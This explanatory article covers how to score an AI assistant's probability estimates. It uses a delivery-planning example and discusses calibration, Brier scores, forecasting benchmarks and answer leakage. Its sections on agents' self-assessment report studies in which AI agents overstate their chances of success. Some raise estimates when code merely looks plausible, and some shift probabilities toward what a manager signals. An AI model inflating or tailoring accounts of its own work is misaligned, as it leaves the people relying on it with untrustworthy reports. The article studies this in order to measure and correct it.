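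Where a plan depends on other people, the simulator can include several versions of their behaviour. Ni and colleagues recommend planning against a range of possible moves by the other players instead of a single prediction. For the delivery plan, these could be rival hauliers who keep to their usual loading times, arrive early or take every free slot. Each candidate plan should be tested against the same versions, just as each should be tested in the same snow. The proportions of these versions are another assumed scenario mix, though, and the list will omit behaviour that nobody thought of. It may also omit reactions to the plan itself, such as rivals changing their hours once the company's lorries start arriving at six.

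Readers can estimate how much luck contributed to a reported success rate if they know how many plans the assistant tried and how many runs each had. If the 87% was the best of 20 equally good drafts with 1,000 runs each, luck accounts for about two points. With 50 runs each, it would account for about nine. The count of plans should come from the software's log and include abandoned drafts and reruns with new seeds. This count can make luck seem more important than it was when many drafts are nearly the same, because 1,000 small variations on one route give far fewer than 1,000 independent chances of a lucky result.

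The company can learn little from the number of drafts about how much the simulator's mistakes helped the chosen plan. To find out, it has to test that plan itself in matched trials, because the mistakes that favoured the plan may not have affected the rejected ones.

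## Scoring reported probabilities against outcomes

Matched trials test one particular plan. After a year with the assistant, the delivery company also has a record of many plans, with the stated probability and actual outcome of each. It can use that record to decide how much to trust the next reported probability of 87%.

A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a reported probability is accurate. A plan with an 87% chance of success fails about one time in eight, and a plan with a 70% chance also usually succeeds, so neither one failure nor one success can show whether the 87% figure is right. A success is only 1.24 times as likely if the true chance is 87% rather than 70% (0.87 / 0.70), and a failure is 2.3 times as likely if it is 70% rather than 87% (0.30 / 0.13).

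The evidence builds up over many plans. If ten plans each get "87%" and seven succeed, luck is a reasonable explanation, since a true rate of 87% would produce seven or fewer successes 13% of the time. If 100 plans get "87%" and 70 succeed, the corresponding chance is below one in 100,000. Both calculations assume that the plans succeed or fail independently. If one snowstorm caused most of the 30 failures, they are much weaker evidence that 87% was too high.

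### Calibration and the Brier score

The assistant in the larger example is poorly calibrated, because its stated probability is 17 points above the success rate. The Brier score turns such errors into a single number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. For the 100 plans,

Brier score = (70 × (0.87 − 1)² + 30 × (0.87 − 0)²) / 100 = 0.239

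If the assistant had stated 70% each time, the score would have been

(70 × (0.70 − 1)² + 30 × (0.70 − 0)²) / 100 = 0.210

The difference, 0.029, is the square of the calibration error of 0.17. Multiplying out the brackets shows that this holds for any stated probability p and success rate s:

s(1 − p)² + (1 − s)p² = (p − s)² + s(1 − s)

Only the first term on the right depends on p, and it is zero when p equals s. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% therefore expects the best score from stating 70%. Scoring rules that reward honesty in this way are called proper. Counting correct yes-or-no predictions is not proper, because a forecaster gets the same credit for 51% as for 99% when the plan succeeds.

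### Resolution

An assistant that states 70% for every plan is perfectly calibrated here, but it gives the company no help in choosing between plans. Resolution measures the missing quality, which is how far the success rates of plans with different stated probabilities spread out around the overall rate. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use a standard formula that splits the Brier score into three parts:

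Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed rates. The uncertainty term is s(1 − s), where s is the success rate across the whole set. It equals 0.21 here and does not depend on the forecasts.

Suppose 50 of the 100 plans are routine and 50 are difficult, and 45 of the routine plans and 25 of the difficult ones succeed. The two success rates, 90% and 50%, are each 20 points from the overall 70%, so an assistant that separates the two groups has a resolution of 0.2², or 0.04. The table compares four assistants on these plans. Its last column gives the expected calibration error, a common measure of the average gap between stated and observed rates when forecasts are grouped into bands of similar probability.

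| Stated probabilities | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% for every plan | 0.029 | 0 | 0.239 | 17 points |
| 70% for every plan | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0 points |
| 90% routine, 50% difficult | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 | 0 points |
| 99% routine, 70% difficult | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.194 | 14.5 points |

Although all its probabilities are too high, the assistant in the bottom row scores better than one that always states 70%. A company that relied on it and accepted any plan with a stated chance of success of at least 65% would accept the difficult plans, and half of them would fail. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives the same warning about forecasters who distinguish likely events from unlikely ones well but are overconfident.

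Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because outcomes are more uncertain in some sets than in others. If 95% of a company's plans succeed, an assistant that always states 95% scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about any plan. Li, Li and Cong therefore compared six language models with a forecaster that always states the base rate, the overall frequency of "yes". Their questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. On the more recent questions, the base-rate forecaster scored 0.216. Four Claude models without access to search did modestly better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worse, scoring 0.234.

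### Agents' confidence in their own work

AI agents are often badly overconfident about whether their own work will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before the work, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code. This second agent could read files but not run tests.

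| Model | True success rate | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Before the work began, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates of its chance of success averaged 99%. The estimates fell as the work went on, but by about the same amount for successful and failed attempts, so the drop did not help predict failure.

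The estimates also barely distinguished successes from failures. In a random pair of one successful and one failed task, a useful estimate should be higher for the success much more than half the time. Estimates made after seeing the finished code were higher for the success 51–58% of the time, depending on the model. Estimates made before the work did slightly better, at 53–64%, although 100 tasks are too few to establish the difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the reviewer's estimate. In one case, the estimate rose from 45% to 82% when the reviewer saw the code, which then failed.

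Asking the reviewer to look for bugs first reduced the expected calibration error from 42 to 30 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad code by the same amount, so it improved calibration but not resolution. A second opinion from another model helped little. Before attempting the tasks, all three models made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of them, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

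An earlier study by Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model it tested was overconfident on 1,140 shorter Python tasks, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. The models then chose whether to accept each contract in a series of nine. A contract paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a failure, and the tasks were chosen so that a model could solve about half. Even after seeing the results of the contracts they had accepted, all the models still expected to succeed more than half the time, although some, including the Claude Sonnet models, became choosier and earned more. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so their losses came mainly from overestimating their chances of success.

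More recent models show the same fault when they do research. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. Each agent built a forecasting model and stated the probability that this forecasting model would beat the historical average over the next 360 months. The results below are for the cases in which the agents predicted success.

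| Agent | Average stated probability | Share that beat the average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 8% |

The agents predicted success when they put its probability at 50% or more. Looking only at those predictions does not explain the gap, because a calibrated forecaster's high estimates match the outcomes as well as its low ones do. The exact percentages also added almost nothing to the yes-or-no predictions. Using both could improve the Brier score by at most 0.005 over using the yes-or-no predictions alone.

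Liu also found that the verdicts depended on what the agents were told to expect. Given the same data, GPT-6.1 Terra predicted success in 34% of cases when told that such forecasts were very unlikely to work, and in 87% when told that earlier research had found a real signal. A manager who tells the assistant that a plan looks promising may therefore get a higher probability.

### Why estimates of other agents were better

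Language models can produce well-calibrated estimates of success under other conditions. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates and revise them after reading each other's reasons. In its calibration test, five copies of a model, each playing a different expert, estimated in a single round how well an AI agent had done on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The copies saw the other agents' results but not that agent's. The average estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 differed from the true rates by 4.5 to 6.1 points, with an expected calibration error of 1.6 to 4.1 points.

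Among other differences from self-assessment, the models estimated a success rate over many attempts instead of the result of one. This does not explain the better calibration, because the estimates of finished code in Kaddour and colleagues' study were 34 to 55 points too high even when averaged over all 100 tasks. The better calibration was not due to newer models either.

The other agents' results probably explain much of the difference. Averaging those results, without a language model, gave errors of 12 to 20 points, far smaller than the errors in self-assessment. Knowing which agents were involved improved the estimates further. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation between estimated and true rates fell from above 0.9 to below zero on two of the three tests. Guesses near the average of the other agents would be expected to produce a negative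 correlation, because leaving out a strong agent lowers that average.

The models were also judging other agents' work, which they may overrate less than their own. No study varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Even in the successful study, the ranges that the simulated experts called plausible contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases.

The easiest lesson for the delivery company to apply is to show the assistant the record of similar plans before asking for a probability. The company can also correct the figure itself, reading the next "87%" as 70% if plans given "87%" have succeeded 70% of the time. Kaddour and colleagues applied a correction of this kind to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates and cut the expected calibration error to one point. But those estimates hardly separated good code from bad, so the corrected ones probably all lie near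 the base rate of 35%, which would make them accurate on average but of little use for choosing between pieces of code.

Training on outcomes can improve calibration too. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating probabilities that matched the eventual results of its attempts at simulated household tasks. Its expected calibration error fell from 42 points to below 12. The model mostly learned which tasks it tends to fail, and was much worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained a larger model on news events. The lowest calibration error after training was 4.3 points, down from 11, and the lowest Brier score was 0.165, down from 0.186. Always stating the base rate would score 0.204. Two versions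 of the model, trained with different proper scoring rules, produced these two results.

### How forecasting benchmarks work

Tests of forecasting on public events provide many more scored probabilities than any record of plans. The tests differ mainly in where their questions come from and what the forecaster is allowed to know.

ForecastBench collects questions from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and data sources before anyone knows the answers, and scores the forecasts as the events happen. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used its records to combine forecasts from different models. In 11 of 16 comparisons, a weighted average of two weaker models' forecasts matched or beat the strongest single model.

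*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, which adds 20 market events a day and gives every model the same news and prices. Differences in score then reflect how well the models use information instead of how well they find it. The market's forecast serves as a baseline. If a contract that pays $1 for "yes" costs 80 cents, that forecast is 80%.

Market prices are a hard baseline to beat. *Foresight Arena* (2026) notes that prices on busy markets are already close to calibrated, so even a skilled forecaster can improve on the market's Brier score by only about 0.01 to 0.03. It takes many questions to distinguish such a small advantage from luck.

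*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays past events to test how well models forecast them. It tested 12 models on 230 Polymarket events from spring 2026. The models forecast each event on several dates, and on each date they could read only articles already published, drawn from an archive of dated news. The score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, and on a yes-or-no question it is twice the ordinary Brier score. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546, worse than the market's 0.498. Giving every answer equal probability would have scored 0.771.

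Traders may have known things that were missing from the archive, so the gap does not measure reasoning alone. The choice of events also affects the gap. Ye and colleagues dropped events where the market had been nearly certain of the right answer, which makes the market look worse. They kept events with small price movements only if the price had drifted towards the right answer, which makes the market look better.

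### AI systems and skilled human forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people. Human forecasters were still ahead in February, when the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark. Metaculus projected that AI models would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

Systems built for forecasting caught up sooner. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means "statistically indistinguishable", which allows a small difference in either direction. On September 5 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan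 Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Telling the Future, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares tournament results to exhibition matches. The winner of a large tournament is usually partly lucky, as is the plan that scores best out of many. Luck is a weaker explanation for AI systems taking three of the top five places, though how much weaker depends on how many of the entrants were AI systems. The ForecastBench result supports the same conclusion and does not depend on who won.

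It is less clear that this skill extends to plans. Judging a plan means answering a conditional question, such as whether the lorries will arrive on time if they take a particular route. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

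### Whether simulation improves forecasts

Forecast-Dojo's instructions recommend that agents simulate when several uncertain quantities interact, such as the remaining games of a season, errors in polls, or a volatile price that may cross a threshold. The agent then simulates many paths and counts the outcomes. If it would have to make up the inputs, it should not simulate, because "a guess passed through a simulation remains a guess". The result of a simulation is only one piece of evidence towards the final probability.

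All 12 models did better with tools than without, but Ye and colleagues switched on news search and Python code together, so this does not show that simulation helped. Most of the benefit probably came from the news, since forecasts improved about ten times as much between dates with plenty of new evidence as between dates with little.

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, came closer to testing the value of calculation. Their agent, AuditForecast, first chooses a mathematical model for the question, looks up the inputs and calculates a base probability. It then lists relevant facts that the model leaves out and gives each a multiplier, which is meant to be the chance of seeing that fact if the answer is yes, divided by the chance if the answer is no. With the base probability converted to odds,

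final odds = base odds × multiplier₁ × multiplier₂ × …

final probability = final odds / (1 + final odds)

The delivery company could treat a simulated success rate in this way. A rate of 87% gives odds of 0.87 / 0.13, or 6.7. If the dispatcher hears of a fuel shortage, and such news is half as likely before a success as before a failure, the odds fall to 3.3 and the probability to 77%. If the simulator already allows for fuel shortages, this adjustment counts the same risk twice, so AuditForecast has to check each fact against the simulator first.

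On live Polymarket questions, AuditForecast running on GPT-5.4 had a Brier score of 0.1225. An agent that used the same model, searched the web and weighed the evidence in prose scored 0.1342, and the market scored 0.1494. The adjustments helped on average, although the agent tended to make them too large. In a review of the stock questions, 73% of the adjustments moved the probability in the right direction and 66% were about the right size.

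This supports calculating a forecast from an explicit model, but it doesn't test simulation. For questions about what range a stock price would end up in, 91.8% of the forecasts used a formula for the distribution of prices. Simulating prices from the same distribution would give about the same answer, with some sampling error. To isolate the benefit of simulation, researchers would have to give the same agents the same questions and news and allow simulation in only half of the attempts, which neither study did.

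### Forecasts from simulated societies

Some programs, such as MiroFish, simulate a society of AI agents that talk to and influence one another, then base a forecast on what the group does. A run with ten thousand agents produces only one outcome for the group, so the number of agents is not the sample size. The agents may also all share the faults of the same language model.

A simulator with better estimates for individuals can give a worse forecast for the group, because shared errors do not average out, as the 2016 polls showed. If a simulator puts each of 1,000 people's chances of supporting a policy three points too high, its forecast of the group's support is also three points too high. If another simulator's errors are typically ten points per person but unrelated to each other, its group forecast is typically off by only about 0.3 points.

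*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) used simple statistical models to imitate groups of AI agents. In the largest dataset, 32 agents repeatedly updated their opinions after hearing from their neighbours. Including the neighbours' opinions improved predictions for individuals in all 16 settings, but the benefit for group forecasts varied with the conditions. Errors can also grow, because the statistical model predicts each round from its own earlier predictions. In one test, a model with only two states, fitted to the first three rounds, beat a more detailed one that included the network of relationships.

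Itkin scored these forecasts against what other AI agents did, so the results cannot show whether simulated societies predict real ones. Chopra and colleagues, whose work Itkin cites, did compare simulated populations with real data, on infections and employment. A MiroFish forecast, like any other, needs a probability recorded in advance, a clear criterion, and enough outcomes to compare with a simple baseline, however convincing its story about how the simulated public reacted.

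### When the model already knows the outcome

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers often test a forecaster on past events, which is called a back-test. A back-test fails if the forecaster has already seen the answer, and a language model may remember the event from its training data. Liu found that Claude Opus 5.5 could recall some historical investment returns without any tools, so a test on real returns could have measured memory instead of forecasting. Li, Li and Cong cite research that found that telling a model to ignore what it knows does not reproduce real ignorance.

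Researchers usually guard against leaked answers by testing only on events after the model's training data ends, which requires getting the dates right. Li, Li and Cong treated questions settled after June 30, 2025 as new to all four Claude models, but they list a later training cutoff for three of them. Claude Opus 4.1, the only one without a later cutoff, had the best score of the four, so the finding that a model can beat the base rate does not depend on leaked answers.

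Comparing average scores before and after the cutoff may not reveal a leak. In that study, the two averages differed by less than 0.03 for every Claude model. But heavily traded questions, which covered prominent events, were harder than questions about obscure events after the cutoff. They were no harder before it, when the models could have memorised the events.

The evidence given to a forecaster can also reveal the answer. For example, an editor may add the result to a news page that keeps its earlier date. Forecast-Dojo had a publication date for only 58.6% of its articles and used the date of the last change or of the archive copy for the rest. To reduce leaks further, it made its last forecast at least two days before an event closed and used a language model to check the articles for signs of the answer. Turtel and colleagues likewise let the forecaster read only articles from before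 a cutoff date, while a separate system used later articles to determine the outcome.

Even simulated data can leak information about future values. Liu built some of the simulated returns by reusing monthly values from a limited real record. A few of the agents' forecasting models recognised repeated sequences and used them to predict the next month, so Liu based the main results on freshly generated random numbers instead.

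Questions about events that have not happened yet avoid all these leaks, but the forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known. Back-tests are still useful for development, and forecasting companies rerun their systems on snapshots of past data to learn from mistakes. But a version chosen for its back-test score needs to be tested on new questions, just as a chosen plan needs to be tested on fresh scenarios.

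### Plans that nobody carries out

If the company chooses one of two plans, it never learns whether the other would have met the deadline. It cannot rerun the same day on real roads the way a games researcher can replay orders in a rules engine, as in the Diplomacy study. Rejected plans therefore have no outcomes to enter into a Brier score. If the company carries out only plans with a stated chance of at least 80%, it cannot tell from its record whether plans given a 60% chance would succeed 60% of the time.

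Comparing the plans it does carry out can also be misleading. Suppose the simulated success rates of the original and cautious plans in the earlier example are correct for each kind of day, and the dispatcher uses the original plan on calm days and the cautious plan on all others. The company will record success rates of 96% for the original plan and 72% for the cautious one. But on the days when the dispatcher used the cautious plan, the original would have succeeded only 66% of the time. The record correctly shows how often each plan succeeds when the dispatcher chooses it, but not what would happen if the company switched plans.

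Choosing at random solves this problem when both plans are acceptable. If the dispatcher tosses a coin each morning, the two plans face the same mix of days on average, and the company can compare their success rates directly. It should record each plan's stated probability of success before the toss. Choosing at random would be irresponsible if one plan were clearly more dangerous.

Some plans are for emergencies that may never come, or will come only once, like the arrival of superhuman coders in the AI 2027 forecasts. Lorenz and Fritz propose indirect tests for such cases. The forecaster should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should move in the right direction when relevant evidence is added or removed. Failing either test is a reason to reject the estimates, but passing both is weaker evidence in their favor because the similar questions may be easier.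 Agreement with human experts adds some support, though the experts may also be wrong.

In a simulated world, researchers can rerun the same situation as often as they like. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests forecasts in a computer strategy game, proposes scoring each probability against how often the event occurs over many reruns with different seeds. Researchers could then check an "87%" for a single situation almost exactly. This would measure how well the forecaster predicts the game. A delivery company could likewise check whether an assistant's quick estimate matches the results of the company's simulator.
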